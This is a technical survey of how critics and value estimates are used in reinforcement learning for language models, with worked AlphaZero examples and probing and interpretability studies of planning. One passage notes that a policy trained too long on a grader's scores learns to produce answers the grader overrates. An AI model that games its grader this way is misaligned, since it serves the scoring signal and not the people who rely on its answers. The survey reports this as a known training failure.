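PPO did far better than GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks, and the two were almost equal in mathematics. This agrees with Scale AI's finding that critics help more on longer and more complex tasks. EVPO did best on all four tasks, but each score comes from only 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. Choosing the best point in a run also favors methods whose scores fluctuate. Pan and colleagues prove that EVPO's advantage estimates are never noisier than those of PPO or GRPO, but the proof assumes that EV is known exactly, whereas the program has to estimate it from a small group of answers. Less noise in one update doesn't guarantee a better policy at the end of training.

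### Other ways to redesign the critic

Several other designs change the critic's size, its inputs or the way it produces a value. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues use small critics in asymmetric PPO, which Wei and colleagues list among recent methods with strong reported results against GRPO. A small critic weakens the argument that critics take too much memory, as it did for InstructGPT. SAPO instead saves memory by having the policy and critic share most of a network, which OpenAI stopped doing in 2020.

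*Le Critique*, by Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, studies critics that are given hidden information, such as a reference solution. It also introduces Tether, which mixes a critic's estimate with a baseline from sampled answers, whereas EVPO always uses one or the other. Mixing could be better when both are partly informative, but it requires setting how much weight each gets.

Shan and colleagues had their critic reason in writing because a single pass through a network may not be enough to judge an unfinished solution. SP³O made ordinary critics more accurate by changing only where they were trained, which implies the opposite. Both could be right, because better training may help up to the limit of what a single pass can do.

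Preparing a critic in advance is the most widely supported of these changes. It helped in the VC-PPO, SAO and EVPO experiments, which used different models and tasks. In all three, the critic kept learning alongside the policy, whereas Huang, Wang and colleagues froze DVPO's critic after preparing it. SAO's results suggest that freezing the critic is risky, because one critic update per policy update worked less well than two. DVPO may reduce that risk by also giving the critic samples of the policy's other answers.

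### What small models can show about frontier training

These experiments show that a critic is optional. With 4,096 answers per update, models trained with GRPO and with the two lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO scored within 0.1 points of one another in mathematics. It is therefore hard to tell from a model's test scores whether its developer used a critic.

One also can't tell from the results whether a particular laboratory trains with a critic. To apply the Scale AI results to a frontier model, one would need to know its batch size, the length of its training tasks and the cost of each attempt, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

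Even with those numbers, the estimate would be rough, because Wei and colleagues used one starting model for each type of language task and did not test how policy and critic size affect the point at which GRPO catches up. A larger policy might be less noisy because it succeeds more consistently, or its solutions might be harder for a critic to judge.

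## How AlphaZero uses its value network

In the experiments described so far, the critic only helped to compute updates, and the policy generated its answers without it. AlphaZero's value network also helps to choose every move. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) lists three uses for a value function: as a baseline, as a source of bootstrap targets, and as a guide for planning. PPO uses its critic in the first two ways, while AlphaZero uses its value network for planning and trains without advantages.

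*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started from random play and was given only the rules. Most of its design comes from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go-only program described in more detail in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues).

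### One network with two outputs

AlphaZero's network, with weights θ, reads a board position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The policy head outputs p, a probability for each possible move. The value head outputs v, a prediction of the game's result for the player whose turn it is, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Both heads take their input from the same large stack of layers.

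Sharing a network between policy and critic helped in Go, although OpenAI stopped doing it in 2020. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained shared and separate networks on the same games. The shared network predicted moves slightly less accurately but game results more accurately, and it raised playing strength by about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. They attribute the gain in strength partly to faster computation but mainly to layers that had to serve both purposes. One likely reason for the difference from OpenAI's experience is that AlphaGo Zero's network started from random weights, so it had no pretrained policy for a new value head to damage.

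### How the search chooses a move

Before each move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of a tree, and each legal move leads to a new position. For every move a from a position s, the program keeps three numbers: the prior P(s, a), the probability the policy head assigns to the move; the visit count N(s, a), the number of times the search has tried the move; and Q(s, a), the average value of the positions the search has reached through it.

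The search consists of many simulations, each with three steps.

1. Starting from the root, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
2. The network evaluates that position, which gives a value v and priors for the moves that follow.
3. The program goes back along the path, adds 1 to each visit count and includes v in each average.

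The second term in the selection rule is

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √( Σ_b N(s, b) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) )

where c is a constant that sets the amount of exploration and the sum covers all the moves from s. U is large for moves that the policy head considers likely or that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so Q gradually takes over.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. It then chose a move at random in proportion to the visit counts at the root, which kept the games varied. In matches it played the most visited move.

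The value network lets the program evaluate positions without playing each simulated game to the end. Earlier versions of AlphaGo combined a value network with fast simulated games, called rollouts, but AlphaGo Zero used only the network. Similarly, a critic lets a language model's partial response be evaluated without generating the rest of it.

AlphaZero's search is designed to tolerate a prediction that is badly wrong. Silver, Hubert and colleagues point out that traditional chess programs assume best play by both sides, so one large error can reach the root of the search tree and decide the move. AlphaZero averages over all the positions it has examined below a move, so errors in different directions tend to cancel.

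### A search with two moves

Suppose a position has only two moves, A and B, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. The policy head favors A, but positions after A always evaluate to 0 and positions after B to 0.6. (In a real search, the average values would change as the tree grew.) The constant c is 1, an untried move has a Q of 0, and a tie on the first simulation goes to the move with the higher prior.

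| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move tried | Visits so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | A | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 | B | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.86 | B | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.80 | B | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.77 | B | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.75 | B | 2, 5 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.73 | B | 2, 6 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.72 | B | 2, 7 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.71 | B | 2, 8 |

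The search starts with A because of A's prior. On the third simulation, B's exploration term is larger than A's, so the search selects B and finds that it has a higher value. The search then keeps selecting B, while A's score slowly rises because A goes unvisited. An eleventh simulation would select A again.

After ten simulations, A has two visits and B has eight. Dividing these counts by ten gives the search probabilities π = (0.2, 0.8), which rank B above A even though the policy head gave A the higher probability. The policy head is then trained to match π for this position.

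### What the network learns from the search

When the game ends, the rules give its result z. For each position in the game, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a · log p_a + k‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss moves the predicted value toward the result of the game. The second moves the policy's probabilities toward those from the search. The third, scaled by a small constant k, discourages large weights.

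In the example, the second term starts at −(0.2 · log 0.7 + 0.8 · log 0.3), or about 1.03. It reaches its minimum, about 0.50, when the policy head outputs 0.2 and 0.8. If the value head predicted 0.1 and the player won, the first term would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

The value head trains on the game's actual result, not on the average value of 0.48 from the ten simulations. A critic does the same when its targets use λ = 1. Both sides searched before every move in that game, so v predicts the result when the network plays with search, not when the policy head plays alone.

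Training therefore works as a loop. The search usually finds better moves than the policy head would have chosen, which is why Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call it a "policy improvement operator". The network learns to imitate the search, so the next search starts from better priors and values.

The loop depends on a value network that rates good moves above bad ones. If both moves in the example had a value of 0, ten simulations would give A seven visits and B three. The target would be 0.7 and 0.3, which the policy head already outputs, so the policy would learn nothing from the search.

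The searches also account for most of the computation. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network, according to *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), the later journal version of the AlphaZero paper. After about nine hours of training in chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a world champion program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million.

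### How this differs from PPO

PPO samples an action from the current policy and adjusts that action's probability after the reward arrives. In the two-move example, it would play A 70% of the time. An accurate critic would predict 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 before the move, so A would have an advantage of −0.18 and B an advantage of +0.42. PPO would also make B more probable, but each game would give PPO the result of only one move, while AlphaZero examines both moves before playing.

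This matters more in text, where the same state rarely comes up twice. Even the answers GRPO samples for one prompt soon diverge, so GRPO seldom compares two different tokens after exactly the same text.

| | AlphaZero | PPO for a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| What is the value estimate for? | Judging positions during the search | Computing advantages |
| Does search produce the training target? | Yes, the policy learns to match the visit counts | No, the policy learns from the answers it sampled |
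| Is there an exact simulator? | Yes, the rules of the game | For adding a token, yes; for a user's reply or a reader's judgment, no |
| Where does the reward come from? | The rules, which score the finished game | A reward model or an automatic checker, often with a KL penalty |
| Does the value network help to choose actions? | Yes, in every search | Normally not |

A program can perfectly simulate adding a token to a text, because the result is always the same longer text. But a chat model has no exact rule for what happens outside its own answer or, in RLHF, for whether the finished answer is good.

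AlphaZero can improve without human games because every line of play it searches could really occur, and the rules of the game determine the correct score of every finished game. More computation therefore produces additional correct information about the game. In principle, a search with enough simulations would find the best move even with a poor value network, because it would reach the true results at the ends of the tree.

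A chat model trained only on another model's grades has no such source of new information. Training can make it use its existing knowledge more reliably, but the grades contain no facts that the grader lacked. If training goes on too long, the policy also tends to produce answers that the grader overrates, like the summaries without spaces described earlier. Automatic checkers for mathematics and programming are closer to the rules of a game, because they can detect wrong answers that the policy and every available grader would have accepted.

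### Playing without the search

AlphaZero's policy head can also play on its own by choosing the move with the highest probability. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind tested this with AlphaGo Zero and reported an Elo rating of 3,055 for the network without search and 5,185 for the complete program with five seconds per move.

Searching during play added more than 2,000 points to the rating. But the network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. AlphaGo Fan had a rating of 3,144 and searched using 176 graphics processors. The policy head had evidently learned a great deal from the searches it was trained to imitate.

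AlphaZero's network can produce a strong move without a search program running first. Even then, the network might do something like look-ahead internally, a possibility researchers have investigated in chess networks by examining their internal states.

### Using a chat model's critic to search

Training a chat model with PPO produces the two networks that an AlphaZero-style search needs, a policy and a critic, but developers usually discard the critic. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) introduces and tests PPO-MCTS, a method that keeps the critic and runs a tree search before every token. The policy supplies the priors, the critic evaluates the unfinished texts, and the program chooses the next token from the visit counts.

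AlphaZero's search needed two changes to work with a critic trained by PPO. First, its averages account for the KL penalty, because PPO trains the critic to predict reward after penalties. Second, an untried token starts with the critic's value for the text before it instead of 0, because the critic's values could be in the tens and the search hardly explored when tokens started at 0.

In one test, the goal was a cheerful continuation of a gloomy text that began "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". The policy's most likely next word was "bad", which led to a negative sentence. The search looked a few steps further and chose "person", which led to a positive one.

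Over the whole test, PPO-MCTS produced a positive continuation 87% of the time, compared with 52% for the same policy without search. When the goal was a negative continuation, the figures were 91% and 65%. Sampling 50 complete continuations and keeping the one the critic scored highest hardly helped, though selecting with the reward model might have worked better. Human evaluators found the continuations produced with search closer to the desired sentiment but less relevant to the topic.

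The gains were smaller for a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless, which is the closest of their tests to ChatGPT:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1.718 |
| Search guided by the reward model | 1.700 |
| Search guided by the critic | 1.753 |

The second row shows the practical difference between a reward model and a critic. Guiding the search with the reward model gave slightly worse results than not searching, probably because reward models learn to score complete answers rather than partial ones.

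The results show that an RLHF critic can contain information that the policy does not fully use when it generates text without the critic. But using that information with S simulations per token takes about 2S times as long as ordinary generation if the policy and critic are the same size. With the 50 simulations used for the sentiment test, a 100-token answer would need about 10,000 network passes instead of 100. Reusing parts of the tree from one token to the next saves some of this computation.

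PPO-MCTS uses its value network while acting, as AlphaZero does, but the search never changes the policy's weights. Liu and colleagues suggest training on the search results as future work. They expect that building a tree would take longer than sampling an answer, and that the visit counts may be a weak training signal when there are so many possible tokens. With 50 simulations spread over 50 candidate tokens, for example, many tokens would get one visit or none, so the counts would be little help in identifying the best one.

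### Using search to train language models

Other researchers have tried to reproduce AlphaZero's full training loop with language models. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) presents a framework called TS-LLM, which uses tree search both to produce answers and to train the model, and reports improvements from both. Each move in the tree can be a single token, but the framework also works with other kinds of trees. These results show that the loop can work for some language tasks, but not that it works better than ordinary reinforcement learning for a large chat model.

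DeepSeek tried something similar while developing R1 but gave up, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the attempt in a section on failed methods. DeepSeek divided answers into smaller parts so that the search could explore them systematically. A value model trained in advance guided the search to answers. DeepSeek then trained both the policy and the value model on those answers and repeated the process.

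The report gives two main reasons for the failure. The first is the size of the search space. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion ways to write the next two tokens, far more than the number of ways to play the next two moves in chess. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend from each point, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that this could leave the model stuck with answers that were better only than their close neighbors.

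The second reason is that DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that could judge small steps. The value model guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search produces. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness, value flattening, in PPO critics. A value model that can't tell good steps from bad ones would stall DeepSeek's loop, just as equal values left the policy unchanged in the two-move example.

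*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that tree search with a pretrained value model can improve answers during inference, which agrees with the PPO-MCTS results. DeepSeek could not achieve repeated improvement, in which each round of search produces a better model for the next. This failure is good evidence that repeated improvement was difficult with the methods of early 2025, but one company's attempt cannot show that it is impossible.

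One way to shrink the search space is to make each move longer. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search while training a reasoning model on problems with checkable answers, and each step in its tree is at most 256 tokens long. A path is limited to 16,384 tokens, or at most about 64 steps, which is comparable to the length of a chess game. The 256-token length was a compromise among several lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens. Longer steps give the search fewer places to branch, so it is more likely to miss a correct solution.

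Formal mathematics is a better fit for AlphaZero's method because it has exact rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Its network suggests steps and estimates how promising an unfinished proof is, and a tree search uses both, much as in AlphaZero. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people translated them into Lean.

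In AlphaProof, Lean determines exactly what remains to be proved after each step and accepts a finished proof only if it is correct. The rules of chess play the same role in AlphaZero. A chat model has no equivalent when it answers an ordinary question. AlphaProof therefore shows that a language model can be part of an AlphaZero-style system, but it is not evidence that developers train general chat models this way.

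### Tree search and a long chain of thought

Reasoning models write long chains of thought that can look like a search. A model might try one method, reach a contradiction and write that it will try another. The process differs from tree search in how the alternatives arise and what happens to them.

In tree search, a separate program chooses which continuation to examine next. It can return to an earlier position exactly as it was, and results from one branch affect the others only through the stored averages and visit counts. A chain of thought is a single sequence of tokens, so when the model abandons a method, the failed attempt stays in the text, where it can help the model avoid the same mistake or lead to further errors. The model has no visit counts and can turn back without a value network. Any judgment that an approach is failing comes from the policy itself, either in the text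 or in its internal state.

In the train journey example, a tree search might give "2 hours 20 minutes" a higher value than "3 hours 20 minutes" and show the user only the first. A reasoning model might write "3 hours 20 minutes", check the subtraction and correct itself. Both reach the right answer, but only the tree search needs a value estimate from outside the policy.

AlphaZero's policy learns to match the results of a search at each position, whereas R1 learned to write long chains of thought from the scores of its complete answers. R1's training did not use tree search, which DeepSeek had tried and abandoned.

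## Value estimates and planning found inside trained models

A language model can contain information about value even if nobody trained it with a critic. Researchers have used models' internal states to predict the models' success rates, including for an OpenAI model and two models that their developer fine-tuned without reinforcement learning. Planning is harder to establish. The strongest evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban and chess, while the evidence from language models is more limited and partly negative.

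### The advantages in a policy's probabilities

In theory, one can calculate advantages without a critic by comparing a trained policy's token probabilities with the reference model's. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived this in *From r to Q* by applying the mathematics of DPO to single tokens instead of whole answers.

As with DPO, the starting point is the best possible policy for the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. For single tokens, it satisfies

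π_opt(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

Here V(s) is the value of the text before the token, and Q(s, a) is a value that takes the choice of token a into account:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · log π_ref(a | s) + V(s′)

where s′ is the text with the token added. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second gives

β · log( π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

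The right side has the same form as the critic's prediction error in PPO with γ = 1. When the values are exact, it equals the token's advantage.

Suppose an answer needs one more token. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to a right token and a wrong one, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The best policy gives the right token a probability of 0.881. The value before the token is 0.72, which is the expected reward of 0.88 minus an expected penalty of 0.16. The right token's advantage is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, which equals the left side of the equation, 0.5 × log(0.881/0.5). For the wrong token, both sides equal −0.72.

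If the only reward comes at the end, the intermediate values cancel when the left side is summed over the first t tokens. The total is V(sₜ) − V(s₀), the change in value since the start of the answer. Someone with access to both models could therefore track how the value changes without training a critic.

The equation holds only if the policy is the best one for the reward and penalty, which real training only approximates. Adding a token must also always lead to the same next state, which fails when an agent receives unpredictable results from a tool, and the value after the end of the answer must be zero. If a developer trains without a KL penalty, as some now do for reasoning models, β is zero and the equation gives no information about advantages.

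None of these conditions involves a critic. If PPO and GRPO both reached the best policy for the same goal, the two policies would contain the same advantages.

However, the equation can't show that a particular model has learned anything about the reward its developer cares about, so that takes an experiment. Rafailov and colleagues also show that any language model is the best policy for some reward function. This includes a network with random weights, whose reward function would be meaningless.

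Their own experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one example, the poster had been offered an entry-level job at $38,000. The researchers changed the summary to say $250,000 and a management position, then calculated the log ratio for each token. The ratios changed mainly at the two errors, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. This is promising, but a few examples don't establish how often it works.

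They also tested beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step. In theory, searching for a probable answer under the best policy is equivalent to using a value function to search for a high reward. Keeping five partial answers improved the model's win rate against the test data's preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more made the summaries longer and worse. Unlike PPO-MCTS, this method needs only the policy and no critic. Beam search can also help models for reasons unrelated to the theory, so the gain is weak evidence for it.

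### Reading a success rate from internal states

A more direct way to look for value information is to train a probe, a small model meant to predict something from a network's internal states. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) describes POISE, a method that uses a probe to supply the baseline for reinforcement learning.

The probe is a linear regression that predicts how often the model answers a given prompt correctly. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it has 5,123 inputs: the average internal state over the last ten tokens of the prompt, the same average for the last ten tokens of the reasoning, and three measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens.

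For comparison, the researchers trained a full-sized critic on the same 4,096 examples. To test both methods, they had the model answer each new prompt eight times and measured its success rate. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the measured rates on one set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Critic | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.83 |
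| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 comparisons across the four models and five datasets. The datasets also covered programming, tool use and instruction following.

The probe's success on gpt-oss shows that at least one OpenAI model contains information about its own chances of success, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI trained that model with a critic. DeepSeek made the two R1-Distill models by training smaller models to imitate R1's answers, without a reinforcement learning stage. A probe worked on them too, so a model can contain this kind of information without having been trained with a critic.

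The comparison with the critic was uneven, because the critic received only the prompt, while the probe also used the states from a complete answer. In a separate test on Qwen3, a probe that used only the prompt's states had a correlation of 0.57, below the critic's 0.68 in the table, while one that used only the reasoning states reached 0.82. Most of the probe's lead therefore seems to come from access to an attempt at the problem, rather than from an advantage of using internal states.

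The probe also differs from a critic that follows an answer token by token, because it reads the model's states near the end of an attempt and predicts the average result for the prompt. If those states reflect the model's confidence in its answer, that alone would help identify easy prompts. The experiment doesn't show that the states reflect a mistake in the middle of an answer, where the PPO critics studied by Li and colleagues performed poorly.

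In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026) looked for information of that second kind. They report a small set of "value neurons", whose activity predicts the value of the current state, and "dopamine neurons", whose activity follows the prediction error from one reasoning step to the next. The names come from an analogy with the brain. The paper also reports that the dopamine neurons can act as a process reward model to guide search, which would require some ability to tell good steps from bad ones.

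### Training with the probe as the baseline

POISE can't use the probe's prediction for an answer as the baseline for that same answer. The earlier proof allows a baseline that depends on the prompt, but this prediction also depends on the tokens the policy sampled. A confident, correct answer might get a high baseline and therefore a small advantage, even though training should encourage that answer.

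Choi and colleagues solve this by sampling two answers to each prompt. The probe computes each answer's baseline from the other answer's states, so, as in RLOO, neither baseline depends on the answer it is used to evaluate. In a mathematics experiment, a model trained this way scored 50.1%, while a model trained without the exchange, using one answer per prompt, scored 40.7%.

POISE also did slightly better than PPO with a separate full-sized critic. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, Qwen3 scored 58.1% with POISE and 57.2% with PPO, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 49.9% with POISE and 49.3% with PPO. These results show that a tiny probe can come close to the performance of a second large network, though the gaps are too small to show that the probe is better.

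This makes it harder to say whether a developer trained "with a critic." The probe outputs a value estimate and keeps learning as the policy changes, so one could call it a very small explicit critic. It adds about 5,000 weights to a model with 4 billion. The probe reads the policy's states but doesn't train them, so its accuracy depends on information the policy already carries.

### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

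A probe can find information that the model does not use for the purpose the researcher has in mind. Suppose a model usually fails at geometry and succeeds at algebra. Its internal states must differ between the two subjects, because it has to write about triangles in one case and equations in the other. A probe could therefore predict the model's success rate from the subject alone, even if the model does not use any estimate of its chances of success.

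A sufficiently complex probe could solve part of the problem itself from the information in the prompt, and its success would then reveal little about the model. Simple linear probes reduce this risk. Researchers can also train the same type of probe on the raw input or on a crude feature for comparison. Choi and colleagues found that answer length gave a correlation of only 0.49, so their probe had not merely learned that long answers tend to be wrong. However, a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network could store it in a more complicated form.

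To test whether a network uses the information, researchers change its internal state and observe whether its behavior changes as expected. For example, if raising a reasoning model's internal estimate of failure made it abandon its current method more often, that would be evidence that the estimate affects its decisions. Xu and Yuksekgonul report causal evidence for their value neurons, which goes further than probing alone. POISE doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because the training program uses the probe's prediction without passing it to the policy.

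### How training without a critic might assign credit

GRPO and RLOO give every token in an answer the same advantage, yet they train strong reasoning models. This works partly because of averaging over many answers. In the train journey example, the slip had the correct average advantage of −0.6 without a critic, but estimating it took many answers. Two hypotheses from 2026 offer possible explanations for why these methods work as well as they do.

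Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that the update itself carries information about value. To update a network, the training program works backward from the objective and calculates how a small change in each internal state would have affected it. In an idealized model where every step is smooth, including the choice of tokens, this calculation satisfies

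E[ ∂Rₜ/∂sₜ | sₜ ] = ∂V(sₜ)/∂sₜ

where Rₜ is the reward from step t onward. The value is the average of that reward over random noise, and if the noise doesn't depend on the state, the derivative of the average equals the average of the derivatives. So the signal that passes backward through the network is, on average, the direction in which a change of state would most increase the value.

Real language models don't meet the condition, because choosing a token is a jump from one word to another. The backward calculation can't pass through that choice. It can still pass through attention, which lets later tokens draw directly on the internal states of earlier ones. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the part that is lost at each token by

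C · √( H / log |vocabulary| )

where H is the entropy of the token probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, and C is a constant for the network. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is about 0.07C for a token with a probability of 99% (if one alternative has the other 1%), and about 0.25C for an even choice between two tokens.

The approximation is therefore best where the policy puts nearly all its probability on one token. The bound is loosest at uncertain tokens, such as the word that determines which method a solution uses, and these may matter most for assigning credit.

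The experiments don't test this difficulty, because the reward was the probability of a single token, which left no credit to divide across a long answer. The researchers took 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and used GRPO to train each one to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. Their formula's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from reinforcement learning. They describe the setup as partly toy-like.

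Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't imply that the deployed model contains a value estimate. The backward signal, which specifies how to change the network's states, exists only during training and disappears once the update is complete. Asadulaev and colleagues also classify PPO as a "critic-free" method, which can mislead because PPO normally trains a critic.

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) offers a different explanation, which is that updates from several answers cancel out. Right and wrong answers to the train question may all contain the words "From 14:40 to 17:00 is". Training raises the probability of those words in the right answers and lowers it in the wrong ones, so the updates largely cancel. The updates to "2 hours" and "3 hours" don't cancel, so the probabilities of those tokens change.

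To test this, the researchers defined a token's value by comparing the expected reward after that token with that after its alternatives. When they repeated GRPO updates on the same batch, the average value gap kept growing between tokens that training made more likely and those it made less likely. This supports the idea that comparing whole answers can distinguish between tokens. Like averaging, this effect comes from how the updates combine and doesn't require any value estimate inside the policy.

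### Sokoban: planning in networks trained with a critic

Sokoban is a good test of planning because a player who pushes a box into a corner can't pull it out again. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to play Sokoban without giving them a search program or a model of the game's rules.

The network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), was trained with an actor-critic algorithm and produced both the move probabilities and a value estimate. Training used the value estimate as a baseline and for some bootstrapping, but the estimate did not help to choose moves. DRC keeps an internal state from one move to the next and can run its layers several times before each move.

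The main version of the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels. A more conventional deep network solved 96%, and an agent designed to simulate future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues then made trained agents wait for up to ten steps before their first move. With this extra time, the DRC agents solved about 5% more of the harder levels, but a simpler recurrent network, a fully connected LSTM, did not improve.

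Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behavior: handling new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. The DRC agents met this definition, but a network with good rules of thumb might meet it too. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a DRC agent they had trained in a similar way. They required evidence that the agent formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

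They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 numbers in the agent's internal state for that square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the agent's state contained predictions that were not easy to read from the board. Together, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

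Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

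| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe's pattern | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe's pattern | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses the information, which the probes alone could not show. The researchers did keep adding "never" to the short route at every step, so some of the effect could come from continually steering the agent away from those squares. But they stopped adding the direction pattern once the agent had made the corresponding move, and the agent usually completed the long route anyway. The routes the probes read from the agent's state also changed to match.

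The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the agent's state first contains a direct route, then a longer one after the direct route turns out to be blocked. A broader test gives some support. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately with each round of internal computation. The probes also became able to read this information at about the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from extra time.

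Other studies of the same type of agent support the main finding. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that an agent with only 1.29 million parameters has a plan in its internal state that affects its moves. The agent sometimes moves in a circle before an irreversible push, and its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes which parts of such a network store the paths and which extend them.

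These agents were all trained with a critic, but the interventions changed their planned moves, not their value estimates. The interventions therefore don't show whether the agents compare plans using anything like the critic's output.

### Chess: look-ahead in a network trained on search results

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero, so its network learns to imitate a tree search that its own value head helps guide. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) tested whether the network looks ahead when it suggests a move without the search.

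"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" examines tactical puzzles in which the best move makes sense only because of what follows. The researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of the network's internal state with the state from a slightly different position and measures the effect on the suggested move. Changing the state at the squares of future moves had unusually large effects. The researchers also disabled attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, and found some that connect future moves with the present one. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in these puzzles.

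This is causal evidence of look-ahead, but only along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines, as a search would. They also caution that chess may favor look-ahead unusually strongly and that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network represents several lines of play. Both results depended strongly on the position, so look-ahead is not a fixed procedure that the network applies every time.

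A network can also look ahead and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to see whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally and is then overridden. It concludes that learned preferences for certain kinds of moves can override the result of look-ahead. How well a network plays therefore doesn't prove whether it looks ahead.

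### Language models: planning in some tasks and not others

The best-known evidence of planning in a chat model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

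When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and ended with it. The model had therefore represented a possible last word in advance, which affected the words before it. This meets the definition of learned planning used here, although the plan covers only one line and there is little evidence that the model predicted and compared the consequences of each ending. Anthropic has not published enough about the model's training to show whether it involved a critic.

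Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They tested Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on the same kind of rhyming task. Gemma improvised, writing the line token by token without first choosing the last word. On short programming problems, it planned in some cases and improvised in others, even when the problems were similar.

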